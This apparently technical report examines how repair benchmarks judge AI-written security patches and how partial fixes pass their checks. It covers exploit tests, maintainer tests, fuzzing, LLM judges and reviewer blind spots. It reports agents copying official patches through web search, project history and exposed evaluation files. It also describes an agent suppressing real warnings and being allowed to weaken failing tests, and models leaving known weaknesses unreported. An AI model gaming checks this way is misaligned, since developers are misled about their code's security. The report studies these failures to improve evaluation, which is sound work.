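In 2026, the share of open-source fixes on GitHub that someone later reported as broken rose about eightfold, after years at a low and steady rate. *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (Markovic, 2026) reports this finding from an analysis by Oren Yomtov of Terra Security. Yomtov searched every published CVE record and every GitHub-reviewed advisory for fixes that a later advisory described as incomplete or open to bypass.

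The analysis doesn't show who or what wrote the fixes. The rise could mean that AI tools are producing more incomplete patches, but it could also mean that more people, with better tools, are looking for gaps in all kinds of patches. Yomtov also found that when attackers were already exploiting a bug, the vendor's fix for it was roughly four times as likely to turn out broken as that vendor's other fixes, probably because more people studied it.

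Broken fixes are also especially common for bugs that developers usually repair with a list of forbidden inputs. Roundcube, an open-source webmail program, had a flaw that let attackers make the server fetch addresses of their choice. In March 2026, its developers blocked links to private network addresses. But the check missed alternative spellings of those addresses, such as `167772161` for `10.0.0.1`, and domain names that an attacker can register to point to them. Closing these gaps took three more CVEs between May and August. This is nearly the same mistake as escaping selected characters in Spring AI.

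Such counts can miss even prominent cases. In February 2026, Microsoft patched a flaw in the Windows Shell that a hacking group was exploiting. Researchers at Akamai then found that a specially made Control Panel item could get around the patch and make Windows send the user's password hash to an attacker. Microsoft fixed the bypass in April under a new CVE number but didn't mention the original CVE in its advisory, so a search for advisories in which vendors acknowledge an incomplete fix could miss it.

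## What do repair benchmarks count as a successful fix?

Most repair benchmarks count a fix as successful if the warning disappears or a known attack fails, and the program still passes its tests. A partial fix can meet these criteria. Some newer benchmarks also run tests that the software's maintainers wrote for the real fix, or compare the repaired program with the official patch. With these added checks, success rates fall by about a third or more, even for strong models.

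The table below lists the criteria roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column applies them to the SSH script from the first section, where the model moved the password out of the code but left the client accepting any host key.

| Criterion | What a partial fix has to do to pass | Does the SSH repair pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The warning is gone | Stop the reported rule from matching | Yes |
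| The supplied exploit fails | Block one attack, by any method | Yes, if the exploit reads the password from the source |
| Existing tests pass | Keep the tested features working | Yes |
| Tests from the maintainers' fix pass | Behave as the maintainers intended on the inputs they chose | Yes, unless a test impersonates the server |
| Behavior matches the official patch | Give the same results on every input that the evaluator compares | Yes, if every comparison uses the genuine server |
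| A person approves the repair | Satisfy someone who may check only the reported weakness | Only if the reviewer overlooks the host key policy |

Benchmarks usually combine several of these criteria. Existing tests are little use alone, because the vulnerable program normally passes them too.

### The warning is gone

*CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes an AI agent that handles warnings from SonarQube, a scanner for bugs, style problems and security weaknesses. The agent first decides whether a warning is a false alarm. If it is, the agent adds a marker that makes SonarQube ignore the warning. Otherwise, it edits the code. It accepts either kind of change only if the project builds, the warning disappears, no new warnings appear, and the tests pass. CORE, an older system in the paper's comparison, used a looser standard in its own evaluation, counting a warning as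 repaired if any one of several candidate patches removed it.

CodeCureAgent, using GPT-4.1 mini, produced an acceptable change for 968 of 1,000 warnings (96.8%) from 106 Java projects. In 303 of those cases, it suppressed the warning as a false alarm. One of the researchers inspected 291 of the 1,000 cases, one for each SonarQube rule in the sample, and judged 251 (86.3%) correct.

| What the agent decided | Cases inspected | Right decision | Right decision and correct change |
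|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the code | 191 | 186 | 170 |
| Suppress the warning | 100 | 81 | 81 |

In nearly half of the 40 errors, the agent dismissed a real warning as a false alarm. The automatic checks did almost nothing to prevent this mistake, since they passed 303 of the agent's 304 attempts to suppress a warning.

The 86.3% figure is weak evidence about security repairs. Only 31 of the 1,000 warnings concerned security, and the reviewer would have counted a repair as correct even if it left a related weakness, as long as it resolved the warning as the rule's documentation advised and otherwise preserved the program's behavior.

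CodeCureAgent's automatic checks would probably accept the SSH repair as well. If the scanner had already reported the host key policy, that warning would not block the change, because it would be neither the warning under repair nor a new one. Suppressing a warning can also hide a related weakness, because the agent's preferred comment, `//NOSONAR`, turns off every SonarQube warning on its line.

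The agent is also allowed to edit failing tests. In one case this was right, because a test that simulated Windows did not handle Windows line endings. But the agent could also weaken a test that failed because the repair was wrong.

### The exploit fails and the existing tests pass

Benchmarks that start from a full vulnerability report usually judge a patch by rerunning an exploit instead of a scanner. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) surveys 13 benchmarks and datasets, seven of which provide security bugs in programs that an evaluator can run. Three of the seven (SEC-bench, ARVO and ExtractFix) check only whether the supplied exploit still triggers an error. PatchAgent and Vul4C also run the project's existing tests, but unless those tests cover the attacked feature, they won't catch a patch that deletes it.

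Benchmarks need both functional tests and a test of the attack. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, 2,735 model-written patches applied cleanly and built. Of these, 588 (21%) passed the functional tests but did not stop the published attack. Another 169 stopped the attack but failed the functional tests, often because they locked out legitimate users. A partial fix passes both checks, so it would be in neither group.

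### A score for partial success

Some evaluations give patches a score instead of a pass or fail. *Why LLMs Fail*, published in March 2026, introduced the Security Repair Score (SRS), which combines an exploit test, Semgrep warnings and functional tests:

```text
S   = P × (1 − min(W_after / max(W_before, 1), 1))
F   = T_passed / T_human
SRS = C × (0.5 × S + 0.5 × F)
```

`S` is the security score. `P` is 1 if the exploit fails against the repaired program and 0 if it succeeds. `W_before` and `W_after` are the numbers of Semgrep warnings before and after the repair. `F` is the functionality score, which compares the number of tests the patch passes with the number the human fix passes. `C` is 1 if the program compiles and 0 otherwise.

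A partial fix can clear the file's only warning, block the supplied exploit, and pass all the functional tests, but still leave a related weakness that Semgrep does not flag.

- S = 1 × (1 − 0/1) = 1
- SRS = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

The partial fix receives a full score. If a file has four warnings and three are unrelated to the vulnerability, a complete repair correctly leaves the unrelated code alone, so three warnings remain.

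- S = 1 × (1 − 3/4) = 0.25
- SRS = 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625

If Semgrep had never flagged the vulnerability itself, the count would be three before and after the repair. The complete repair would then score 0 for security and 0.5 overall. The unchanged program would score about the same, because it compiles and passes nearly all its functional tests.

The study's average score of 0.542 makes the patches look much more successful than they were. Of the 319 patches that a Gemini Flash model wrote for 64 Java vulnerabilities, only 24.8% passed every check, while 10.3% kept the program working but did not stop the exploit.

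The flaw in how the formula counts warnings doesn't seem to have affected these results. The average security score was 0.251, which is also the share of patches that passed the exploit test (80 of 319). That average would be lower if leftover warnings had lowered any of those patches' scores.

The study found only one patch that scored at least 0.8 but less than 1, and concludes that security repair is an all-or-nothing ability, with "no gradient of partial security understanding". The score can't support that conclusion, because a patch that blocks the supplied exploit but leaves another attack open would count as a complete success. Partial fixes could therefore be common among the patches recorded as complete successes.

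### Tests from the maintainers' fix

When maintainers fix a bug, they often add tests that show how the repaired program should behave. Le and colleagues collected 112 bugs whose fixes came with such tests, from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. A patch had to build, withstand ten runs of the exploit and pass the project's existing tests. The researchers then added the maintainers' new tests and ran the suite again.

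| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed existing tests | Passed the maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

With Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' tests. The existing tests had caught very few of these problems.

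One of the bugs is in PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashes because PHP treats the empty array as a string. The official patch corrects how PHP determines which inputs are strings. A more defensive patch could add a check just before the crash and raise an error unless both inputs are strings. Either patch stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests. But the defensive patch also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, a valid call in which PHP should convert the string to a number. A test from the official patch checks this call.

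The defensive patch is not a partial fix, because it breaks a feature but leaves no way to attack. The one-third figure includes both such patches and ones that leave the vulnerability open, so it is not a partial-fix rate.

A partial fix can also pass the maintainers' tests if the maintainers overlooked the same weakness. For example, the incomplete plexus-utils fix from 2016 would have passed a test that tried only `../escape.txt`.

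Le and colleagues also tested what happens when the agent can see the exploit they will later use to check its patch. They used Sonnet 4.0 on the 62 Go bugs, whose exploits are short, readable programs.

| | Without the exploit | With the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that stopped the crash | 43 | 59 |
| Patches that passed the maintainers' new tests | 26 | 30 |

Seeing the exploit helped the agent stop 16 more crashes, but only 4 more patches passed the maintainers' tests. This resembles the bias that arises when the same scanner guides and judges a repair. Each condition had only one run, so the gain of 4 could be due to chance.

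### Leaked answers

Even a strict test is meaningless if the agent can copy the official patch. Le and colleagues describe three ways this happened in runs with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5:

- **Web search.** An agent fetched the official fix within its first four tool calls. It later cited the page in its report.
- **Project history.** The bug description mentioned an earlier, similar bug. The agent searched the project's history for that fix and copied its approach almost line for line.
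- **Evaluation files.** An older set-up gave the agent access to a folder that also contained the official patch. Its edits were identical to that patch.

Looking through a project's history is sensible when repairing a real program, but it spoils a test of whether the agent can work out the fix itself. The researchers' standard setup deletes the history and withholds the official patch from the agent.

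Errors in the evaluation can also make a correct repair look wrong. In one case, an agent fixed a bug in the Fiber web framework and updated a test. The maintainers had changed the same test, so the benchmark couldn't add their version and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' tests.

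### Comparison with the official patch

The simplest way to compare a repair with the official patch is to measure how similar the text is, but a close match can come from the model remembering the patch, and a correct repair can look completely different. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that about 25% of the patches by three agents on SEC-bench were extremely similar to the official ones. Memorisation can't be proved, since the training data is secret and some bugs have one obvious fix.

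Comparing how programs behave avoids some of these problems. PatchBench and Meta's AutoPatchBench, released in April 2025, run the repaired program and the officially fixed version on the same inputs. They generate these inputs by fuzzing (running a program on large numbers of automatically varied inputs).

PatchBench also tests repairs against many variants of the supplied exploit. It fuzzes the vulnerable program for ten minutes near the path that the exploit takes, then for another ten minutes more broadly. It keeps any input that crashes the vulnerable program but not the program with the reference patch, and a repair must withstand every input kept. The search near the exploit finds a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with 4 from the broader search.

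| | PatchBench | AutoPatchBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 213 in C and C++, chosen because the official fix is away from the crash | 136 in C and C++, with a reproducible crash |
| Warning gone | Not a criterion | Not a criterion |
| Supplied exploit | Must fail | Must fail |
| Other attacks | Variants near the exploit, and general fuzzing | Ten minutes of general fuzzing |
| Existing tests | Must pass if they pass with the reference patch | Not run |
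| Tests from the maintainers' fix | Count only if the project's test suite contains them | Not run |
| What must match the official fix | The program's output on harmless inputs | Values inside the program, such as function arguments and results |
| Human review | Researchers checked every reference patch and reviewed some of the repairs that passed | Experts checked 44 patches by one model |

Shen and colleagues criticise AutoPatchBench for comparing values inside the program. Two correct programs can reach the same output in different ways, so the comparison can reject a correct patch. In Meta's own review, it accepted incorrect patches instead. Experts examined 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had passed fuzzing and found only 5 correct. The comparison accepted all 5, along with 7 of the 39 incorrect patches that fuzzing had accepted.

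In Meta's 2025 tests on AutoPatchBench, about 60% of patches built successfully and stopped the supplied crash, but only 5% to 11% passed every check. These results are now mainly of historical interest. Comparing them with PatchBench results wouldn't show which benchmark is stricter, because the PatchBench results come from much newer models.

### A partial fix in mruby

Shen and colleagues give an example of a partial fix in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. The mruby compiler should pack a function call's arguments into an array when there are 15 or more. In one situation it miscounted and left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that ran the call was written to receive an array, so it treated an ordinary value as an array's address and read memory outside the permitted area.

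The official patch corrects the compiler's count. An agent's patch instead added a check for an array at the point where the program had crashed. This stopped the supplied exploit, which assigned a value to part of a string. But a similar assignment to part of an array still caused an invalid read, because it used another routine that lacked the check. A benchmark that tests only the supplied exploit would count this repair as a success.

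On PatchBench, the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the supplied exploit in 207 of 213 tasks.

| What happened to the 207 patches | Number |
|---|---|
| Passed every check | 126 |
| Still crashed on another input | 33 |
| Survived the crashing inputs but failed another check | 48 |

The 33 patches that still crashed, about 16% of those that stopped the exploit, are the most likely partial fixes, though some may not qualify because they also broke the program. Some of the 48 patches in the last row may also leave the vulnerability open. Eighteen patches failed only the comparison of outputs. The researchers reviewed those by hand and judged that none had properly fixed the vulnerability.

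Even a patch that passes every check may not be a full fix. Manual review found that about 7% of Codex's successful patches, or roughly nine of the 126, left part of the root cause in place. Fuzzing had not produced an input that exposed the problem.

These rates do not apply to vulnerabilities in general. The researchers chose bugs where the crash report points to the wrong part of the program, which makes agents more likely to attempt a superficial repair. They also moved each bug to a newer version of the software and changed the surrounding code so that agents could not simply reuse the original patch.

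The choice of criterion can change which agent looks better. The agent framework OpenHands stopped the supplied exploit in 96.2% of tasks with GPT-5 and 77.9% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. But it passed every check in slightly more tasks with Gemini (44.1%) than with GPT-5 (42.3%).

### When the official patch is wrong

The access-control study tested how reliable official patches are by running those for 46 vulnerabilities through the same checks as the models' patches. Five of the official patches failed, and in each of those cases at least one model-written patch passed.

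| Vulnerability | Software | Did the official patch stop the attack? | Did legitimate use still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-4505 | OpenEMR, medical records | Yes | No |
| CVE-2023-2946 | OpenEMR | Yes | No |
| CVE-2022-4684 | Usememos, note-taking | No | Yes |
| CVE-2022-4802 | Usememos | No | No |
| CVE-2022-4803 | Usememos | No | Yes |

CVE-2022-4505 is the appointment bug from the first section, whose patch could lock patients out of one of their own appointments. OpenEMR released that patch in August 2022 and corrected it almost two years later. Gemini 3.5 Flash avoided the mistake by looking up the appointment's owner in the database and comparing it with the logged-in patient.

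OpenEMR's patch for CVE-2023-2946 was meant to keep reception staff from viewing or changing prescriptions. It used the wrong name for the permission, so doctors could not prescribe either. OpenEMR corrected the error in May 2023, a day after a user reported that doctors were locked out. Any benchmark that used the original patch as its standard would have scored repairs that locked doctors out above those that let them prescribe.

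An official patch can also pass every test and still be partial. Apache InLong, a system for moving data between services, let users delete other people's data sources. The official fix in April 2023 added permission checks to the reported functions, but a closely related function, `forceDelete`, remained unprotected for more than three years. Several models added the missing check while repairing the original vulnerability, without being asked to look at that function. The researchers confirmed that an attack on `forceDelete` worked and reported the flaw to the maintainers, who released a fix in June 2026.

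A benchmark that ran only the reported attack would give the official patch and the more complete repairs the same score. One that rewarded similarity to the official patch could even score the more complete repairs lower. The FLAWED study's outcome classes carry a similar risk because graders used the maintainers' patches as the reference. PatchBench reduces the problem by checking every reference patch by hand and discarding tasks where the official patch misses the root cause.

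### Human review and Copilot Autofix

Human reviewers can notice weaknesses that no test covers, but their verdict depends on what they look for. The reviewer of CodeCureAgent's changes checked whether they resolved the reported warnings. The reviewers of PatchBench's successful repairs looked for the root cause and found some of the repairs incomplete. A reviewer who checked only whether the password was gone from the SSH script would approve the repair.

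GitHub's Copilot Autofix relies on this kind of review. GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* describes a language model that uses the code and the scan results to suggest fixes for scanner alerts. In the basic version, the user reviews and applies a single suggestion. A newer version, agentic autofix, also reruns CodeQL to check its repair.

According to GitHub, agentic autofix works on a "best-effort basis" and uses CodeQL's standard code-scanning suite for the re-scan. It therefore can't confirm that it has resolved alerts from custom queries or the extended security suite. A clean re-scan also wouldn't show that the billing script from the second section had been fixed, because the standard suite leaves out the certificate query.

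GitHub's warning covers only whether the original alert is really resolved, not whether the repair is complete. In its documentation for Copilot Autofix in Azure DevOps, Microsoft warns more broadly that suggestions may not be correct, complete or secure. It advises users to check that the alert is resolved and that the change causes no new issues. A partial fix can also pass that check, because the remaining weakness was there before the repair and so it isn't a new issue.

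## How can an evaluation measure the weakness that remains?

An evaluator can measure the weaknesses that remain after a repair by listing related weaknesses beforehand, then attacking each one in the repaired code with tests the model has never seen. The procedure below is original to this report, though most of its parts come from published benchmarks.

1. Declare the neighbourhood of each finding, and write an exploit test for every weakness in it.
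2. Run those tests and the functional tests on the original program.
3. Give the model the finding and the code, but not the exploit tests, and let it make the repair.
4. Re-scan the code to see whether the finding is gone.
5. Run the functional tests again. A failure counts against the repair only if the original program passed the same test.
6. Attack the repaired program with an exploit for the reported weakness and with every neighbourhood test.

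*Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark of real Python vulnerabilities, already pairs exploit tests with functional tests. Iranmanesh and colleagues hid their evaluation attacks until the repair was over, and their system undid any change the repairing model made to the attack files it could see. The new parts here are the scanner finding as a starting point and a neighbourhood that can include a different type of weakness, such as the host key check next to a hard-coded password.

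Step 2 is needed to tell a weakness that the model left alone from one that it created.

| Attack on the original program | Attack on the repaired program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The repair closed the weakness |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Residual weakness |
| Fails | Succeeds | New weakness |
| Fails | Fails | There was nothing to repair |

If none of the neighbourhood attacks succeeds against the original program, its repair can't be a partial fix. Including many such programs would make the rate of partial fixes look low, so the evaluator should leave them out or report them separately.

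Exploit tests can be wrong too, so each one should also run against a full, handwritten repair. Iranmanesh and colleagues did something similar with official patches, writing 324 attacks that worked on the vulnerable programs and failed after the patch. They wrote another 66 that still worked after the patch, covering 40 of their 101 vulnerabilities, and maintainers later closed 14 of these gaps. A reference repair therefore needs checking as well.

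The size of the neighbourhood affects the result. For the `verify=False` finding, a natural starting point is MITRE's entry for CWE-295, which lists more specific weaknesses such as failing to check the hostname, the expiry date or whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. Python's `requests` library doesn't check revocation by default, so if the evaluator included revocation, even the full repair from the second section would count as partial. That may be the right verdict for a bank, but in a general benchmark it would make nearly every repair look bad. The evaluator should publish the list of declared weaknesses along with the rate.

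### Test servers for certificates and host keys

The billing and backup scripts from the second section need six test servers in total. Two are genuine servers that the repaired clients must still accept, and four are impostors.

| Test server | What the client meets | What a fully repaired client does |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine billing server | A current certificate for `billing.corp.example` from the company's certificate authority (CA) | Connects |
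| Untrusted certificate | The right name and dates, but a home-made CA signed the certificate | Refuses |
| Certificate for another hostname | A current certificate from the company's CA, but for `wiki.corp.example` | Refuses |
| Genuine SSH server | The key that the client's key file lists for this server | Connects |
| Unknown host key | A server that the key file doesn't list | Refuses |
| Changed host key | A different key from the one that the file lists for this server | Refuses |

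Each impostor has exactly one defect. If the certificate for the wrong hostname also came from an untrusted CA, a client with no hostname check would still refuse it, and the test would miss the weakness. Both certificate tests are needed because the client with `check_hostname` turned off refuses the home-made certificate but sends the token to the server with the certificate for `wiki.corp.example`. An evaluator who also declared expiry dates would add a server with an expired certificate.

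*MASTG-DEMO-0048*, an example from the security non-profit OWASP, uses the same method on an Android app. The app connects to a public test site whose certificate is for the wrong hostname. The type of connection it uses ignores the app's network security settings, so the connection succeeds even if those settings are fully secure, and someone who only read them would miss the flaw.

The client has to connect to the test server using the real hostname, `billing.corp.example`. Changing the address in the script to `localhost` would change the name that the client checks, so the test machine should resolve `billing.corp.example` to the test server instead.

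An error message doesn't prove that the client refused an impostor, because the client may have sent its secret before the error. It may also catch the error and try again without verification. OWASP's *MASWE 0052* advises apps to end the connection whenever validation fails. The test server should therefore keep running after the first refusal and record any secret it receives. For the unknown host key, the test could look like this:

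```python
def test_unknown_host_key():
    server = FakeSSHServer("files.example.com", host_key=new_key())
    run_backup_script(known_hosts="empty.txt")
    assert server.handshakes >= 1       # if not, the run is inconclusive
    assert server.login_attempts == 0   # if not, the attack worked
```

The first assertion is needed because a script that crashes before connecting also sends no password. Iranmanesh and colleagues sort every attack into reproduced, blocked or inconclusive, and give a repair no credit for an inconclusive run. Otherwise, a timeout or a failed build would count as a successful defence.

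Software updates can cause such failures. Paramiko's *Changelog* lists no change to the host key policies in versions 4.0 and 5.0, but version 5.0, released in May 2026, dropped several methods based on the outdated hash function SHA-1. Version 5.0 can't connect to an old test server that offers only those methods, no matter who runs the server.

### Why the unknown-key test exposes AutoAddPolicy

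Paramiko applies the missing host key policy only when it has no key for the server, so the result of each test depends on both the policy and whether the client loads the key file.

| Client | Genuine server | Unknown key | Changed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| `AutoAddPolicy`, no keys loaded | Connects | Connects | Connects |
| `AutoAddPolicy`, key file loaded | Connects | Connects | Refuses |
| `RejectPolicy`, no keys loaded | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
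| `RejectPolicy`, key file loaded | Connects | Refuses | Refuses |

The original backup script loads no keys, so it treats a changed key like any other unknown key and fails both attack tests. Suppose a model adds a line that loads the key file but keeps `AutoAddPolicy`. The edited script and the full repair both pass the changed-key test, but only the full repair passes the unknown-key test.

Failing the unknown-key test doesn't always mean an attacker can get in. If the script only connects to one server, and that server's key is always on file, the policy never applies. The evaluator has to decide in advance whether the key could be missing in normal use, for example on a newly installed machine. The failure is a residual weakness if it could, and otherwise only a warning that the protection depends on a file.

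Paramiko's developers test these cases in much the same way. Their test suite, which Debian distributes with the source code, starts a small SSH server and connects to it with different clients. A client with an empty key list connects under `AutoAddPolicy` and raises an error under `RejectPolicy`. A client with the wrong key stored raises an error even under the permissive `WarningPolicy`. These tests check the library, but an evaluator can use the same approach to test scripts that call it.

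Running the genuine server first can spoil the unknown-key test. Under `AutoAddPolicy`, Paramiko may save that server's key to the client's key file, which turns the unknown-key test into a changed-key test. Each test should therefore start with a new process and a fresh copy of the key file.

The port number also matters. Paramiko looks up a server on the standard SSH port, 22, by its plain name, but on port 2222 it looks for `[files.example.com]:2222`. A key file with only the plain name doesn't match, so Paramiko treats even the genuine server as unknown, and a full repair would look like a broken program.

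### Three rates and a worked example

Three rates summarise the results. A repair is "cleared" if the re-scan no longer reports the original finding, and "working" if it passes the functional tests, including the connections to genuine servers.

```text
closure rate     = cleared repairs / all repairs
full-repair rate = cleared, working repairs that pass every neighbourhood test / all repairs
residual rate    = cleared, working repairs that fail a neighbourhood test
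                   / all cleared, working repairs
```

As an invented example, suppose a model attempts 100 repairs. The re-scan clears 90 of them, 82 of those work, and 60 of the 82 pass every neighbourhood test. For simplicity, assume that all 82 working repairs withstand an attack on the reported weakness, and that every attack that succeeds after a repair also succeeded on the original program.

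| Rate | Calculation | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure rate | 90 / 100 | 90.0% | 82.6–94.5% |
| Full-repair rate | 60 / 100 | 60.0% | 50.2–69.1% |
| Residual rate | (82 − 60) / 82 | 26.8% | 18.4–37.3% |

When a developer sees a clean re-scan and passing tests, their repair is one of the 82, so the residual rate is the relevant rate for them. In this example, about one in four of those repairs still has a weakness that an attacker can use.

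The confidence intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual approximation when samples are small or rates are near 0% or 100%. For a proportion `p` among `n` repairs, with `z` = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

```text
( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )
```

The formula assumes that the repairs are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose the 100 repairs are five attempts at each of 20 programs. A model that misses the host key check once will probably miss it again, so five attempts at one program provide less information than one attempt at each of five programs. If the correlation between attempts at the same program is 0.5, the 82 repairs provide about as much information as 32 independent ones, and the interval for the residual rate widens to about 15–44%. This problem is extreme in the FLAWED study, which has 6,080 patches for six vulnerabilities.

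The residual rate can also mislead when reported alone. Suppose another model breaks most programs, so that only 20 of its 100 repairs are cleared and working, and 18 of these pass every neighbourhood test. Its residual rate is 10%, which looks much better than 26.8%, but its full-repair rate is only 18%. An evaluation should report all three rates.

A residual rate of zero would mean only that no repair failed a test for a declared weakness, so the repairs could still be insecure.

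### What other oracles miss

Test servers work well for certificates and host keys because the correct behavior is easy to state. For other weaknesses, an evaluator may have to rely on less direct checks.

| Oracle | What it tends to miss | Does it catch the host key problem in the SSH repair? |
|---|---|---|
| Second scanner | Anything without a matching rule | Yes, if its host key rule is on |
| Variant exploits | Weaknesses outside the scope of the search, and attacks that it doesn't find in time | No, if the search covers only the reported weakness |
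| Fuzzing | Flaws that don't cause a crash or another visible error | No |
| LLM judge | Insecure code that looks normal | Sometimes |
| Expert review | Problems that the reviewers weren't looking for | Yes, if they check how the script connects |

A second scanner takes little effort to run, but it may share rules with the first. CodeQL labels its host key query as high precision, but the query would still miss the custom `LogUnknownKey` class from the second section.

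**Variant exploits.** Iranmanesh and colleagues had an AI agent attack each repaired program after the patch had blocked the original exploit. In 41% of runs, the agent found another exploit that worked. Some of these may have been close copies of earlier ones, because the study had no automatic check that they differed in substance. The repairs came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so the share could well be lower for stronger models. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a repair is complete. In four runs, the agent was still finding new exploits in the fourth and last round, so more rounds might have found others.

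**Fuzzing** suits memory errors, where a bad input crashes the program. A client that accepts an impostor's host key doesn't crash, so fuzzing wouldn't reveal that weakness even if it ran for 12 hours instead of ten minutes.

**LLM judges.** In September 2026, Trad, Chen and colleagues measured how well scanners and language models recognise insecure repairs (*Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*). Each insecure repair passed the project's functional tests but contained a weakness that the researchers had deliberately caused.

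| Detector | What it examined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | The patch | 29.3% |
| Semgrep | The patch | 49.5% |
| Average of four LLM judges | The patch and the scanner findings | 55.4% |
| Average of the same four judges | The same, plus the description of the issue | 65.9% |
| Best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The same, plus the description of the issue | 75.8% |

The two scanners averaged 39.4%. Bandit flagged only 10–13% of the insecure repairs and Semgrep 32–40%.

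Even the best judge's result is less impressive than it looks. The study's figures imply that about four in five of the repairs were insecure, so a detector that rejected every repair would have been right about 80% of the time, though it would be useless in practice because it would reject the good repairs too. Accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of secure and insecure repairs. It also depends on the benchmark. With the same information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 98.1% accurate on an older set of insecure repairs.

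These weaknesses were new to the code, whereas a partial fix leaves an old one in place. The line containing it may not appear in the patch, so a judge needs to see the whole file. Models newer than the four in the study would probably do better, but nobody seems to have measured how well any judge detects partial fixes.

A judge can also produce a plausible rate from wrong verdicts. Suppose a judge catches 70% of partial fixes and wrongly rejects 10% of full repairs. Among the 82 repairs in the worked example, it would reject about 15 of the 22 partial fixes and 6 of the 60 full repairs. The measured rate of partial fixes would then be 21 of 82, or 26%, close to the true rate of 27%. But the judge would miss 7 partial fixes, and 6 of the 21 repairs it rejected would be full repairs. An evaluator who uses a judge should therefore check a sample of its verdicts against exploit tests.

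**Expert review.** People can notice weaknesses that nobody wrote a test for, if they look for them. In the study by Iranmanesh and colleagues, two reviewers checked each patch for unwanted changes, weakened security checks and new risks, without knowing which system had produced it. They accepted 98 patches and rejected one. When the researchers then ran the hidden attacks, only 76 patches blocked every attack that the official fix blocks, so about 22 of the accepted patches were less complete than that fix. The reviewers were told to look for damage that a patch might do, not gaps that it might leave, so this doesn't show that experts can't find such gaps.

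*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) asked experts about completeness. It explains that automated oracles no longer distinguish between the latest repair agents, because nearly all of them pass. But expert review can't keep up with the number of patches models now produce, so the paper suggests a program that would flag likely symptom fixes for human review, such as patches that change only the functions that were running when the crash occurred.

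### Should a model lose marks for what nobody asked it to fix?

Every benchmark has to decide whether to mark a model down for a weakness the prompt did not name, such as the host key policy when the prompt named only the hard-coded password. Doing so may seem unfair, and there seems to be no published debate about it. Iranmanesh and colleagues counted a further attack only if it exploited "the same reported weakness and security boundary", although it could use a different input or enter the program elsewhere. Under that rule, a model would lose marks for leaving the billing client without a hostname check, because the finding was already about certificate validation. It would not lose marks for the SSH script's host key policy, because accepting unknown keys is a different weakness from storing a password in the code.

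The main argument for a narrow repair is that it is easier for people to review. A reviewer can check one changed line in a minute and easily undo it if it causes trouble. Extra changes make it easier to overlook something. Trad and colleagues examined 600 cases in which a language model acting as a judge had failed to recognise an insecure repair. In 359 of them, the judge had mistaken the insecure code for part of an ordinary bug fix or feature. Human reviewers could make the same mistake with a long patch.

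Unrequested changes also carry risks. If a model switches the backup script to `RejectPolicy` without having the server's key, the backups stop. In the study by Belozerov and colleagues, models added protection to code that was already safe. A benchmark that rewarded only the most complete repair would encourage more of these changes.

However, the developer's real aim is to keep the password secret, which the narrow repair doesn't do. It may make things worse, because people take a closed warning as a sign that they no longer need to look at that code. The official patch for Apache InLong left a gap that stayed open for more than three years. A benchmark that penalised every extra change would have marked down the models that closed that gap unprompted.

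There are strong reasons for a model to keep its edits small, but they don't justify leaving a related weakness unreported. A model can change one line and mention the other problem in its summary, or submit a separate patch for it. Doing so adds almost no work to the review, and it is the best available response when the full repair needs information the model lacks, such as a host key.

A reasonable rule is to require a fix when the remaining weakness is in the protection that the warning was about, and to accept a clear report when it is in a different one. Under this rule, the billing client has to check the hostname, but a model that repairs the SSH script can leave the policy unchanged if it reports the weakness to the developer.

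People will disagree about borderline cases, so an evaluation should publish separate counts instead of a single score. The table below gives these counts for two invented models, using the 82 working, cleared repairs from the worked example.

| What the model did about the neighbouring weaknesses | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed them all | 60 | 60 |
| Left at least one open, but reported every one it left | 15 | 2 |
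| Left at least one open without mentioning it | 7 | 20 |

Both models have a residual rate of 26.8%, but Model A leaves the developer unaware of a weakness in 8.5% of these repairs, compared with 24.4% for Model B. Readers who favour narrow repairs can add the first two rows, and those who want the whole protection fixed can count only the first.

Real models may be closer to Model B, since the coding agents Sun and colleagues tested on new code rarely mentioned vulnerabilities they could identify when asked.

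A report should count only if it names the line and explains what an attacker could do. Otherwise, a model could earn credit by ending every answer with general advice to check host keys. The evaluator should also run the model on programs with no neighbouring weakness and count the false reports. When a system merges repairs automatically and nobody reads the model's summary, reporting a weakness helps only if the report blocks the merge or opens a new ticket.

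## What makes automated repairs more complete, and at what cost?

Repairs are more complete when the system gathers new evidence about the weakness, for example by attacking its own patch or tracing a crash to its origin. Two studies from 2026 measured modest gains from this, each at nearly five times the model cost of a simpler repair. Cheaper measures exist for scanner findings, such as giving the model the right host keys, but nobody seems to have tested whether they prevent partial fixes.

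### Looking for the root cause before editing

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, from May 2026, introduced Kumushi, a system that repairs crashes in C and C++ programs. It starts with an input that crashes the program and an error report that lists the functions running at that moment, known as the crash stack. The mistake that caused the crash may be in a function that finished much earlier. Kumushi therefore widens the search before it edits anything:

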